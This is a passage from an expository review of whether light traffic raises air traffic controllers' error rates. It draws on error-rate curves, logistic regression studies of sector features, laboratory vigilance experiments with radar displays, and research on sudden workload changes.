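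Murphy had reason to expect sector counts to rise and fall with daily traffic totals. Under Little's law, a result in queueing theory, the average number of aircraft in a sector equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay. If the average crossing time stays the same, doubling the number of flights doubles the average number of aircraft in the sector. Murphy checked this against three months of data from the Miami centre, where traffic had varied a lot, and found that sectors spent more time with high counts when total traffic was higher. This supports using daily traffic as a stand-in for average load, but it does not show when in the day the errors happened.

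Schroeder and colleagues describe a pattern that seems to conflict with this. National traffic was the best predictor of the number of errors, but as it grew, traffic in the sector at the time of an error generally stayed the same. This may be because facilities cap the number of aircraft in a sector and open more sectors when demand rises. Growth would then fill the quieter hours without raising the peaks much.

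The Poisson model's standard errors probably make its exponents look more precise than they are, because Seelhorst and Hansen treated each facility-day as independent, even though a difficult layout affects the same facility every day. The model also failed to reproduce the pattern of errors at 15 of the 16 approach facilities when all recorded errors were included. For the most serious errors, it fitted 11 of the 16.

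### Whether reporting explains the exponents

Because the approach facilities relied on self-reporting, their numbers partly reflect willingness to report. In June 2007, the FAA stopped counting the mildest losses of separation as operational errors, which gave controllers less reason to hide them. In Seelhorst and Hansen's model, which adjusts for traffic and weather, recorded losses, including the mildest, nearly doubled after the change. Even the most serious ones rose by about a third.

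A 45-day audit of the New York approach facility in 2005 had a far larger effect. It uncovered many unreported errors, and the facility's recorded errors in that period were about 46 times what the model would otherwise have predicted. The facility's absolute numbers are hard to trust very far when an audit can change them that much.

The estimated exponent will be biased if people report a different proportion of errors in light traffic than in heavy traffic. They might report a smaller proportion, because a controller alone at a quiet position has nobody nearby to notice an error. Light traffic would then look safer than it is, and the exponent would be too high. They might also report a larger proportion, because a controller in heavy traffic may not notice a small infringement or have time to deal with it.

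The en route centres detected errors automatically. If concealment in light traffic had produced the steep rise at the approach facilities, the rise at the centres should have been shallower, but the exponent there was higher. Staff at the centres could still misclassify a detected error, but underreporting is unlikely to be the main reason errors rise faster than traffic.

### How errors differ from ordinary traffic

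Another approach is to compare the traffic just before an error with traffic when nothing went wrong. In *Prediction and Classification of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics*, Pfleiderer and Manning (2007) took five-minute traffic samples around 120 errors at the Indianapolis en route centre from 2001 to 2003. Where possible, they paired each with a routine sample from 2005 in the same sector, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day, which gave them 109 routine samples. They then looked for the traffic features that best distinguished the two groups, using logistic regression, which estimates the odds that a sample belongs to one group or the other.

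The models classified 80 percent of samples correctly in high-altitude sectors and 79 percent in low-altitude sectors, compared with about half for guessing. In high-altitude sectors, the most useful feature was the number of turns. Each extra turn multiplied the odds that a sample came from an error by 2.28, and each extra climbing or descending aircraft multiplied them by 1.26. Errors were also more likely when aircraft stayed longer under the sector's control.

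In low-altitude sectors, the strongest predictor was the number of "point outs", in which a controller gets a second controller's approval for an aircraft to pass through the second controller's airspace without a handoff. Each point out multiplied the odds by 3.30. Handoffs and turns also mattered. Pfleiderer and Manning tested the total number of aircraft as well, but it contributed nothing further.

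The amount of traffic may still matter despite this last result. The number of handoffs was closely correlated with the number of aircraft (0.72), so a model that includes handoffs already contains most of the information about traffic. But the result suggests that a count of aircraft is a crude measure of how hard they are to handle.

The study had serious problems, and Pfleiderer, Scroggins and Manning (2009), in *Logistic Regression Analysis of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics*, called it flawed. The routine samples came from at least a year after the errors, so changes at the centre in the meantime could have affected the comparison. Some of the turns were also controllers' attempts to separate aircraft that were already converging, and the model would count those turns as signs that an error was coming.

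They repeated the work with errors and routine traffic from the same year, 2003. They ended each error sample at the moment separation was lost, removed turns and altitude changes that controllers had ordered to avoid the error, and chose the routine samples at random. The new model, built from 48 errors and 48 routine samples, classified 78 percent of them correctly. It classified 71 percent correctly in a test on 2,667 other samples.

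The strongest predictor this time was the number of intersecting flight paths. Each additional intersection multiplied the odds of an error by 4.94, although with so few samples the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.9 and 13. Part of this relationship is almost circular, because the measure projected each aircraft's path ten minutes ahead and so, in the minutes before an error, would often include the pair about to lose separation. Turns and handoffs, which also remained in the model, are less affected by this problem.

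The averages from the second study suggest more directly that errors happened in busier traffic than usual. Samples in the half-error, half-routine group averaged 4.54 handoffs in five minutes, while those in the larger test group, which was almost entirely routine, averaged 3.75. If the routine samples in both groups were alike, the error samples averaged about 5.3, or roughly 40 percent more than ordinary traffic. The real difference may be larger, because the routine samples were recorded between early morning and evening, which left out the quietest hours of the night.

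These models would not make a useful alarm. In the test group, the 2009 model identified 51 of the 71 errors but also flagged 767 routine samples as errors, so only 6 percent of its warnings were right. Errors are far rarer in real operations than in that group, so nearly every warning would be false.

The errors that the models missed may be more relevant to underload. In the 2009 study, between 24 and 30 percent of errors occurred in traffic that looked routine, with few turns, handoffs or crossing paths. Some of these could have happened because the controller's attention drifted in easy traffic. They could equally have come from a misheard altitude, bad weather or some unmeasured feature of the sector. Even if underload caused all of them, it would explain fewer than a third of the errors at this centre.

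### Per hour, per aircraft or per pair

Most of the rates so far are errors per hour, but other denominators are just as reasonable and can rank traffic levels differently. In the invented sector at the start, the risk per hour was nearly eight times as high with 14 aircraft as with 5. The risk per aircraft was only 2.8 times as high, and the risk per pair of aircraft was about 14 percent lower, because the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the square of the number of aircraft. The same errors could therefore support either a headline that heavy traffic is dangerous or one that controllers perform better under pressure.

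Murphy's fitted curve gives the following rates:

| Aircraft in the sector | Errors per million hours | Per million aircraft-hours | Per million pair-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 19 | 12.7 |
| 9 | 545 | 61 | 15.1 |
| 14 | 1,593 | 114 | 17.5 |

Here heavy traffic is riskier both per hour and per pair of aircraft. Going from 4 aircraft to 14 makes an hour 21 times as risky but raises the risk for each pair by only 38 percent. Most of the extra danger in a busy sector therefore comes from the greater number of possible conflicts, and any decline in the controller's performance explains only a small part.

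The right denominator depends on the question. A supervisor deciding when to add a second controller needs the risk per hour, while a passenger is more interested in the risk per flight. The best measure of whether light traffic makes controllers less attentive would be the proportion of conflicts they fail to resolve, and the closest substitute in these data is the risk per pair of aircraft. By this measure too, controllers did no worse with 4 aircraft than with 14. But the 38 percent difference is small enough that a modest error in the exponent could remove it. With an exponent of 2, the risk per pair would be slightly higher in light traffic.

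Error statistics are easily misread when the denominator is wrong, as figures on climbing and descending aircraft show. Pfleiderer and Manning cite an FAA analysis which found that 85 percent of errors in 1986 involved at least one aircraft changing altitude, although airline flights spent only 42 percent of their time climbing or descending. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an error involves two aircraft. If each has a 42 percent chance of changing altitude, the chance that at least one is doing so is 66 percent. Altitude changes are still more common in errors than expected, but by much less than the twofold difference between 85 and 42 suggests.

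Comparisons between sectors have a similar weakness. Pfleiderer and colleagues criticised earlier studies of the Chicago and Atlanta centres for counting errors per sector without adjusting for how long each sector was open. A sector open day and night will tend to have more errors than one open only for the afternoon rush, whatever its traffic is like.

Some safety measures do not account for the amount of traffic. The FAA's *Operational Metrics* include the number of high-risk losses of separation per thousand losses of separation. This ratio can show whether losses are becoming more dangerous, but it would not change if light traffic doubled the number of losses and left the mix the same. Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, notes that error rates, conversely, show how often errors happen without directly measuring the safety risk. *Air Navigation Safety Performance*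 (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, proposes using the time to conflict as well as compliance with the separation minimum. Such a measure would help to answer the underload question if analysts also recorded how many aircraft the controller was handling.

As in the older files, Seelhorst and Hansen found that the day's traffic had no significant effect on how serious an error was, at either type of facility. They found signs that errors were less severe in poor weather, even though rain, fog and strong wind made errors more frequent. They suggested that controllers may be more alert when the weather is bad. This is the closest their data come to showing an underload effect, but they had no measure of alertness. At the en route centres, the main evidence for the weather effect was that serious errors were more common on warmer days, and temperature is a very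 loose measure of good weather.

### What the curves could miss

A power law has the same shape at every traffic level, so fitting one could hide a rise in risk when a sector is almost empty, which is when we would most expect a controller's attention to wander. Murphy and Shapiro left out counts below three when they fitted curves for individual centres, so those curves contain no information about traffic that light.

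Murphy's national curve gives about 14 errors per million hours for a sector with two aircraft. Even if the true rate were five times as high because of a very large underload effect that the curve doesn't show, two aircraft would still be slightly safer per hour than four. The true rate would have to be 39 times the predicted rate for an hour with two aircraft to be as risky as an hour with nine.

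An hour of light traffic is unlikely to be riskier than an hour of heavy traffic, because only 1 percent of the en route errors in MITRE's later analysis happened with two aircraft in the sector. If hours with two aircraft were as risky as the average hour, they would make up only 1 percent of all hours. Sectors most often have four aircraft, so they probably have two much more than 1 percent of the time. With a single aircraft, a loss of separation is possible only if someone else is responsible for the other aircraft, so the risk must eventually fall as a sector empties.

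Light and heavy traffic also differ in ways that the curves don't account for. Sleepiness at night should raise the error rate for light hours. Busy sectors often have a second controller to help, which should lower the rate for heavy hours. Both would make the curves flatter than they would be for one rested controller working alone, yet they are still steep. Complexity may make them steeper, because sectors tend to be busy where routes cross and aircraft climb and descend towards large airports.

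An average over all hours with the same number of aircraft can also hide differences between those hours. Six aircraft after a long quiet spell and six just after a rush count the same in Murphy's data, as do a controller's first minutes at the position and the end of a long session. Light traffic could be unusually risky in some of these circumstances and still be safe on average.

The collapse in air traffic in 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, is a natural test of the curves. If traffic fell by half everywhere and nothing else changed, an exponent of 2 would mean that errors fell to a quarter of their previous number and errors per flight fell by half. With an exponent of 2.5, errors would fall to about 18 percent of their previous number. If the weak underload claim were right, errors per flight would rise instead.

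Counts of flights and errors would not be enough to decide between these predictions. Facilities can combine sectors when traffic falls, so national figures can understate how many aircraft each controller handles. Controllers who had handled little traffic for months might also have been out of practice, which could raise the error rate without any lapse in attention. A fair test would need the number of aircraft at each position, minute by minute, as well as which sectors were combined and how recently each controller had worked normal traffic.

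## Experiments on detecting conflicts while monitoring a quiet radar display

If underload exists, controllers should fail to resolve a larger share of conflicts when traffic is light. Error files can't show this share directly because they contain only the failures. In a laboratory, researchers can put the same number of conflicts on a display with 8 aircraft and on one with 16, then count the misses on each.

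The FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute in Oklahoma City ran a series of such experiments between 1975 and 1990. Richard Thackray and his colleagues wanted to know whether controllers could stay attentive in future systems where computers did most of the work, so participants spent nearly all their time watching aircraft rather than directing them.

### Few aircraft against many

Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, divided 48 male students into three groups that watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Each aircraft had a label showing its altitude and speed. About every three minutes, one of the altitudes changed to 999, which stood for a fault that the computer had failed to notice. The students had to press a button as soon as they saw the change.

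Participants took an average of 2.5 seconds to notice a signal with 4 aircraft on the display, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Some of this increase is unavoidable because more labels take longer to read. A better test of attention is whether people became slower during the session. The groups with 4 and 8 aircraft showed no significant slowing, but the group with 16 did. Their longest delays grew from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 seconds in the last, while their shortest delays hardly changed.

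This is the opposite of what we would expect if light traffic made people inattentive. However, the signal was so obvious that the students missed only one out of 1,920, so the experiment could hardly have revealed a small loss of attention in the lighter groups.

Thackray and Touchstone (1985), in *The Effect of Visual Taskload on Critical Flicker Frequency (CFF) Change*, used a harder signal. They asked 40 students to watch 8 or 16 aircraft on two flight paths that did not cross, and to report when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Nothing on the screen marked these pairs, so the students had to keep comparing labels. There were 12 pairs to compare with 8 aircraft, and 56 with 16 aircraft. Every half-hour, both groups had six same-altitude pairs to find, along with three easy signals in which a row of X's replaced an altitude.

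| | 4 aircraft | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice "999" | 2.5 s | 3.7 s | 7.6 s |
| Slower at "999" over two hours? | No | No | Yes |
| People who missed a same-altitude pair | not tested | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Longest time to find a pair, first half-hour | not tested | 14 s | 39 s |
| Longest time to find a pair, last half-hour | not tested | 22 s | 42 s |

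(The longest times are averages of each person's slowest detection.)

With 8 aircraft, the students missed one same-altitude pair out of 480. With 16, each student missed an average of about 2.2 of 24 pairs, or 9 percent, and the misses nearly tripled from the first hour to the second.

On the same-altitude task, however, detection times rose during the session by similar amounts in both groups. The difference in misses may also exaggerate the difference in attention, because an unnoticed pair disappeared after 90 seconds. Someone who normally needed 40 seconds to find a pair among 16 aircraft could run out of time after a lapse that would only have delayed someone watching 8. Thackray and Touchstone checked for this by looking at the longest detection times. These rose in the group watching 8 aircraft, but not by enough to rule out chance.

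People may lose some attention when they watch a light display for two hours. Even at the end of the session, though, the participants were much better at finding conflicts on a light display than on a crowded one. Giving them more aircraft to keep them alert would have made their detection worse.

Two older experiments, which Thackray and colleagues summarise, gave different results on how much the number of aircraft matters. In 1966, William Howell and colleagues showed people 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols for 100 minutes. Detection slowed in every group, but by far the most with 32 symbols and infrequent signals, where the average time rose from 8 to 22 seconds. In 1961, Jack Adams and colleagues used 6 or 36 symbols for three hours, and detection slowed by about one second with both. Performance did not decline more steeply on the emptier display in any of the four experiments.

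None of these experiments used fewer than four aircraft symbols. Four aircraft is a realistic light load, since it was the most common number in the sectors that Murphy studied. But the experiments do not cover a controller with one or two aircraft, who may have nothing to do for many minutes at a time.

### Missing a conflict with eyes on the screen

Thackray and Touchstone (1988), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, filmed 48 students as they watched 16 aircraft for two hours, to test whether people miss signals because they are dozing or looking elsewhere. The students missed 4 percent of same-altitude pairs in the first hour and 13 percent in the second. Their average detection time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half-hour to 28.8 seconds in the last. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close 2.4 nautical miles in the extra nine seconds.

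Of the 98 misses, 40 were on film clearly enough to analyse. In 39 of these, the student's eyes were open and scanning the display throughout the 90 seconds that the pair was on it, but the student failed to notice the conflict. In the other, the student had looked away. In some of the remaining misses, the student's seating position hid their face, so the full set could include more students who had looked away.

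The films show that a controller can face the radar display and still be inattentive. Evidence in the error files that a controller was facing the display therefore doesn't rule out inattention as a factor in the error.

The students became worse at finding conflicts that required them to compare several labels, but their other abilities showed little decline. They took no longer to decide whether a pair was on a collision course, never missed the rows of X's, and did not forget significantly more of the procedure or move the cursor more slowly. Thackray and Touchstone also compared these results with two earlier experiments that used 16 aircraft and simpler signals. The more comparison a signal required, the longer people took to find it and the more they slowed over time. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers noticed it afterwards and it compares different groups of students.

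Another experiment concerned aircraft that controllers do not expect. In 1986, an Aeromexico DC-9 and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The controller had not seen the small aircraft on his display. To imitate this, Thackray and Touchstone (1990), in *Effects of Monitoring under High and Low Taskload*, had 64 students search for pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on a screen showing 16 aircraft and scattered dots. A small triangle representing an unexpected aircraft appeared twice every half-hour.

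The number of aircraft was always the same, but the time pressure differed. Some students had 26 seconds to find each pair before an alarm sounded, and repeated alarms cost them money. Others had 90 seconds. When the intruder was a plain green triangle, students under high pressure missed 9 out of 64, while those under low pressure missed 2 out of 64. This again suggests that people miss more when they are busier, though with only eight students in each of these groups, one or two inattentive people could account for much of the difference. Making the triangle flash almost eliminated misses at both levels of pressure.

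### Why attention declines

Research on this problem began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why trained observers overlooked submarines on their radar displays. Psychologists have since offered several explanations for the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on, and their predictions for light traffic differ.

Falling arousal, the traditional explanation, can't by itself explain why people did worse with the crowded display in the Oklahoma experiments. The idea is that an uneventful display provides little stimulation, so people become drowsy and notice less. Attention should then fade fastest when there are few aircraft. In the 1985 experiment, however, ratings of sleepiness rose by similar amounts with 8 and 16 aircraft. In the 1977 experiment, heart rate and skin conductance fell in all three groups,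 with no significant difference between them, yet only the group with 16 aircraft became slower.

A more recent explanation is that monitoring uses up mental effort faster than people can restore it. It predicts the opposite, because more aircraft and harder comparisons should tire people sooner. This fits most of the Oklahoma results. Thackray and Touchstone also found some physical evidence of fatigue in 1985, when they measured how fast a light had to flicker before people saw it as steady. This threshold tends to fall with mental fatigue, and it fell by about one flash per second in the group with 16 aircraft but not in the group with 8. However, the two groups reported equal fatigue, and people whose threshold fell further did not miss significantly more pairs.

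The National Research Council cites work by Joel Warm and colleagues showing that even simple vigilance tasks can feel as demanding as solving problems. Warm's group tested whether the effort goes into fighting boredom by giving people advance notice of conflicts on a simulated air traffic display. If it did, the notice should have raised their workload, because having less to do should have made the job more boring. Instead, they reported a lower workload.

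The Council's argument that workload can be high even in light traffic is based on this research. The research explains how a quiet sector could be tiring, but not why it would be more tiring than a busy one. If monitoring four aircraft takes effort, monitoring twelve should take more. Explaining underload requires a further assumption, such as that people try less hard when a task seems easy.

Mind-wandering is a third possibility. When a task leaves someone with spare capacity, their thoughts may drift even while their eyes keep moving over the screen. This should produce occasional long delays among otherwise normal responses, most often in light traffic.

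*Physiological, Subjective, and Performance Correlates of Reported Boredom and Monotony* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1975) reports an experiment in which 45 students watched 6 to 10 aircraft for an hour. Nobody missed a signal, and the group's average response time barely changed. But the eight students who reported the most boredom and monotony had a larger increase in long response times than the eight who reported the least. They also reported more strain and a greater loss of attentiveness. Students gave these ratings after the task, so some may have called it boring because they had noticed their attention slipping.

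The filmed misses and the growth of the longest delays also look like mind-wandering, but both occurred with 16 aircraft, when people should have had the least spare capacity for it. A tired person who reads a label without comparing it properly would look the same on film. To tell mind-wandering from fatigue, researchers would have to interrupt people during the task and ask what they were thinking about.

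Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett proposed in 1964 that people keep looking carefully only as long as looking seems worthwhile. If signals are equally frequent on a display with 16 aircraft and a display with 4, each glance at an aircraft is less likely to reveal a signal on the display with 16. This would explain why attention declined on the crowded display in 1977. It also fits Howell's finding that the decline on crowded displays disappeared when signals came roughly twice as often. It does not fit Adams's results, in which the decline was no greater with 36 symbols than with 6.

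This last explanation is the most worrying for quiet sectors, because a controller with four well-separated aircraft may look at them hundreds of times without finding anything wrong.

### When conflicts are rare

People tend to miss a target more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Because of it, a person who expects almost no conflicts may miss one in the first five minutes of watching. The vigilance decrement is a separate effect that depends on how long someone has been watching, so a person may tire after an hour even if conflicts appear constantly.

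Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows why this can happen even to someone who is fully alert. Suppose that a controller glances at a pair of aircraft and gets an uncertain impression of whether they will conflict. The impression is stronger on average for real conflicts, but the two kinds of pair overlap. The controller must choose how strong it has to be before acting. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs are real conflicts, the choice that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is to act when the evidence favours a conflict by a ratio of at least

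$$\beta = \frac{1-q}{q} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ is the cost of a miss. The rarer conflicts are, the stronger the evidence has to be.

In an invented example, suppose that the average impressions from real conflicts and harmless pairs are three standard deviations apart, and that misses and false alarms are equally costly. An observer who follows this rule would miss the following share of conflicts:

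| Share of pairs that are conflicts | Share of conflicts missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 51% |

The observer's eyesight and alertness are the same in every row. Only the threshold for acting has changed.

For a controller, missing a conflict is far worse than turning an aircraft unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the miss rate in the last row falls back to 7 percent. Experience may help people set the threshold. The National Research Council describes a 1981 study in which André Bisseret found that expert controllers were more willing than trainees to call for action on a possible conflict. The Council also notes that people in vigilance tasks generally become more reluctant to report a signal over time, so a long watch and rare signals can both raise the threshold. Researchers can separate the two effects only by varying how often signals appear as well as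 how long people watch.

The most important gap in the Oklahoma experiments as a test of underload is that they did not measure the low-prevalence effect. Thackray's group kept the number of signals the same on light and heavy displays, which was necessary for a fair comparison of attention, but in a real sector conflicts become rarer as traffic falls. The experiments therefore measured the advantage of having fewer labels to compare in a quiet sector, but not the disadvantage of expecting less trouble.

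The signals were also far more frequent than many of the events that controllers have to catch. Students saw one about every three minutes and had practised responding to them just beforehand. Even the intruders in the 1990 experiment appeared four times an hour. A new rule required aircraft near busy airports to report their altitude automatically. Thackray and Touchstone were concerned that as aircraft without the equipment became rarer there, controllers might be less likely to notice one that entered by mistake.

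Murphy's field data showed no more errors per pair of aircraft with 4 aircraft than with 14, which gives some idea of how large the effect could be. If controllers do miss a larger share of conflicts when conflicts are rare, something else about light traffic must roughly offset this. The shorter search measured in the experiments is an obvious candidate.

### Having little to do and having no control

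A quiet radar position differs from an automated one in ways that could affect attention, though people often treat them as the same problem because both can leave a controller watching a screen. A controller with three aircraft at night has little to do but is still in charge of all of them. They accept each handoff, speak to each pilot and know what altitude each aircraft should be at because they assigned it. Someone supervising 16 automated aircraft has a lot to watch but has made none of the decisions.

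The students in Oklahoma were much closer to the second situation, even in the groups with 4 or 8 aircraft. Their results are therefore better evidence about how many aircraft a person can monitor than about what happens to a controller in charge of a quiet sector.

In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's)*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tried to test the effect of control separately from that of traffic. Sixteen controllers who taught at the FAA Academy watched 16 aircraft for two hours. Ten times every half-hour, an altitude changed to an impossible or unauthorised value. Eight controllers corrected each error themselves with a light pen. The other eight pressed a button when they saw the error, then waited to see whether the computer would correct it, which it always did. The researchers expected the second group to become complacent.

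The controllers backing up the computer were generally slower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group missed only one signal. This is weak evidence that control makes no difference, because with eight people in each group, only a large effect was likely to show up. The two jobs were also very similar, as both consisted almost entirely of watching. Thackray and Touchstone doubted that they could reduce involvement much below the level of the ordinary task.

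Other experiments have had mixed results on whether giving people decisions to make keeps them attentive. In another part of Adams's work, one group pressed a button when a symbol changed, while a second group also had to classify the change. Only the first group's performance declined over three hours. But in the 1988 experiment, the students' performance declined even though they had to decide what each same-altitude pair meant and then resolve the conflicts. They did this work only after finding a pair, so it may have done little to help them find the next one. Real controllers make routine calls and handoffs for all their aircraft, which gives them reasons to look at each one even when nothing is wrong.

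Monotony depends on how varied the work is as well as how much of it there is. In simulator experiments with 32 controllers and observations of ten at work, repetitive traffic contributed to monotony, which appeared as lower physiological activation and greater sleepiness. A steady stream of similar flights could therefore make a sector monotonous even if it wasn't quiet, while a quiet sector with an unusual mix of flights might not be monotonous. Neither the number of aircraft nor the complexity rating in an error report would be a reliable measure of monotony.

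### From students to working controllers

Most participants in the Oklahoma series were university students with no air traffic control training. To see how much this mattered, Thackray and Touchstone compared their 16 controllers with 16 students from an earlier experiment. The controllers found the signals significantly faster. Fourteen controllers missed nothing and the other two missed one signal each, whereas eight of the students missed at least one, and five of those missed two to four. The controllers were older, and half had the slightly different task of backing up the computer, but neither difference would obviously make them faster.

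Both groups slowed by similar amounts in the last half-hour. Experience therefore improved the controllers' performance but did not prevent the decline. On this evidence, Thackray and Touchstone suggested that people may be able to sustain attention on such a task for at most about 90 minutes.

In 1997, the National Research Council found no evidence of a significant vigilance decrement within the two hours that US controllers could normally spend at a position. The controllers in 1982 did slow down within two hours, but they were doing a laboratory task with no radio calls or handoffs. The Council acknowledged that it was unclear whether these duties use up effort and worsen the decline, or keep the controller engaged and prevent it.

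The signals also differ from real conflicts. Noticing an altitude that suddenly changes to 999 takes a quick glance at the right label, while a real conflict usually develops over several minutes and can be visible long before it is urgent. A ten-second delay may not matter if the controller has five minutes to act. But recognising a real conflict can require projecting two crossing paths with different speeds and changing altitudes. The same-altitude task had only two straight paths and one speed, so a controller's attention might fail in ways the task did not test.

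Studies of experienced operators at their own consoles avoid some of these problems. The National Research Council describes one from 1995 in which Ross Pigeau and colleagues added simulated aircraft that the operators could not tell from real ones to the displays of 16 surveillance operators at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The operators became slower over time at identifying aircraft without transponders, the devices that reply to radar with an aircraft's identity, but only on the night shift and only with one size of sector. They did not slow down for aircraft with transponders.

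NORAD operators identify aircraft rather than keep them apart, so their results may not apply directly to controllers. The results suggest that experienced people at work lose attention less easily than students in a laboratory, and that the time of day matters. An effect of time of day would fit the night-time errors at low taskload in the Canadian records. The laboratory participants with reported testing times were tested in the morning or afternoon, so those experiments could not have shown how light traffic and sleepiness combine.

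Real traffic also varies more than laboratory traffic. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) includes a first-hand account from a controller who worked in the tower of their country's busiest airport. The controller describes fairly orderly periods alternating with rapid peaks, and says this is not necessarily easier than constant vigilance. The number of aircraft on the Oklahoma displays stayed constant throughout each session, so the experiments can't show whether a quiet spell leaves someone less prepared for a sudden increase.

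Researchers could answer some of these questions by recording controllers' eye movements, heart rate and number of aircraft handled while they work. According to Grzeszczuk and colleagues, such monitoring systems were still being tested in 2025. They propose starting with volunteers playing simple air traffic games, then using realistic simulators, and finally testing on the job. They present no results yet, and they acknowledge that the games are too simplified to match a controller's work and that tests on the job could disrupt it.

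## Errors when traffic rises suddenly or a controller has just taken over

A danger that comes from a change in load would not show up in the Oklahoma experiments, which kept traffic constant, or in Murphy's curve. A controller might handle either four aircraft or twelve well, but make mistakes during the ten minutes when four become twelve. Light traffic would then be risky because a sudden rise can follow it. A controller who has just taken over a position faces an even sharper change, from no aircraft to every aircraft in the sector.

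### Why a change in load might cause errors

The National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993), edited by Beverly Huey and Christopher Wickens, treats sudden rises in workload as a problem for anyone who may have to respond to a crisis, including soldiers, emergency-room staff and controllers. In the chapter *Recommendations for Research*, the council's panel wrote that case histories suggest people sometimes perform dangerously badly when workload jumps after a quiet period, but it found little research on the subject. Like the error files, case histories leave out the surges that people handled without trouble.

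When traffic rises quickly, a controller's mental picture of the sector can fall out of date. An increase from 4 aircraft to 10 raises the number of pairs from 6 to 45, and the controller has to check the 39 new pairs for conflicts while accepting handoffs and answering each pilot's first call. The radio work may leave too little time for the checking. According to the National Research Council's 1997 review, Jorna reported in 1991 that controllers find that talking to pilots for more than half their time disturbs their awareness of traffic.

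A controller may also keep using methods suited to light traffic for too long. With four aircraft, there is time to think about each one separately, but with twelve, the controller has to spend less time on each and perhaps put some into holding patterns. Sperandio found that controllers do spend less time on each aircraft as traffic increases. A controller who doesn't notice how fast the load is growing may be late to change methods.

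Calls for help can come late for a similar reason. Splitting a sector between two controllers takes work, because the first has to brief the second when there is least time to do it. The best time to split is before the traffic arrives, when a second controller may still seem unnecessary.

Effort could also lag behind demand. In 1993, Rouse and colleagues proposed a model in which the workload people feel depends partly on the workload they felt before. In a simple version of this model, a controller coming out of a quiet spell would at first feel less busy than the traffic warranted, and so might not try hard enough. But in experiments that Wickens and colleagues reported in 1985, people doing two tasks at once shifted effort between them within a few seconds of one becoming harder. A traffic surge usually lasts much longer than that, so slow changes in working methods or late calls for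 help seem more likely to cause trouble than a lag in effort.

A sudden fall in load could also be dangerous. The controller may relax too much, still be tired from the rush, or keep using the hurried methods the rush required. Murphy's opponents were thinking of something like this when they argued that errors happen after traffic peaks.

### Laboratory experiments on load history

People make more mistakes when a task gets harder, whatever their workload was before. To isolate the effect of the change in load, researchers have to compare people doing the same task at the same load who reached that load in different ways.

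*Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (Cox-Fuenzalida, 2007) describes early experiments suggesting that a fall in load harmed performance more than a rise. In 1973, Cumming and Croft repeatedly raised and lowered the difficulty of a listening task, and people did worse while it was getting easier than while it was getting harder. Cumming and Croft thought that people had learned to accept more errors during the hard part and did not realise that it was over. In 1980, Goldberg and Stewart tested this idea by adding a visual cue that showed when the load was rising or falling, but people still did worse when it was falling.

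Matthews found in 1986 that people did worse for up to a minute after the load suddenly fell, but not after it suddenly rose. He suggested that they had adapted well to the higher load but kept working just as frantically when they no longer needed to.

Cox-Fuenzalida pointed out serious flaws in all three studies. The first two gave people no practice and did not measure their performance at a steady load, so learning during the test could have distorted the results. Matthews did include a comparison group, but its members had worked at a low load for 80 minutes without interruption, while the others had switched between high and low loads for the same time.

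The 2007 experiment was designed to avoid these problems. Cox-Fuenzalida randomly assigned 198 psychology students to a sudden rise or a sudden fall in load. The students listened to digits through headphones and pressed a key whenever three digits in a row were odd, even and odd, such as 7-8-3. Each three-minute trial contained ten of these sequences. The students heard 90 digits at low load, or one every 2 seconds, and 225 at high load, or one every 0.8 seconds.

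As in the earlier work, performance got worse after the load fell. Over a longer period, however, either a rise or a fall in load could make people less accurate and slower to respond. In a follow-up study, other participants had the same training but worked at a fixed load. Their results suggested that the decline came from the change in load and not simply from fatigue.

The experiment was also meant to show why people do worse after a fall in load. Matthews thought they are still working too hard, in which case they should press the key when there is no target. Cox-Fuenzalida favoured the explanation that they are recovering from the earlier effort, which should make them miss targets instead. Missed targets would be more dangerous for a controller.

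In *Workload History Effects*, Cox-Fuenzalida, Beeler and Sohl (2006) gave 149 undergraduates a short-term memory task and also found that accuracy dropped after both sudden rises and sudden falls in workload. In *The effects of workload history on dual task performance*, 204 undergraduates did a memory task while listening for signals. Their accuracy fell significantly whether the load went from medium to low or from low to medium.

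Other laboratory results do not fit this pattern. Cox-Fuenzalida cites a 1975 experiment by Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl in which people watching for rare signals did better when the display slowed down and worse when it sped up. In a more recent simulation of drone control, both sudden and gradual changes in load improved performance on the main task and a secondary one. The effect of a change in load therefore probably depends on the task.

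These results are also hard to apply to a radar sector. In the digit task, the load changed from one trial to the next, and the students could not prepare for the change or slow it down. Traffic usually builds up over several minutes, and a controller can see aircraft approaching the boundary, delay some of them, or ask for a second controller. These options might remove most of the harm, but a controller can also act too late, which the experiments could not test.

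### Simulated traffic that rises and falls

In *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, Edwards, Gabets and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested changes in load with a more realistic task, a 90-minute air traffic simulation. Demand went from high to low and back to high in one version, and from low to high and back to low in the other. This let them compare periods that had the same demand but followed different levels of demand.

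Participants reported higher workload for the same traffic when they had started from low demand, and more fatigue in a quiet period when it followed a busy one. The first result is the opposite of what we would expect if felt workload simply lagged behind demand, and it gives no sign that controllers coming out of a quiet spell underestimated the traffic.

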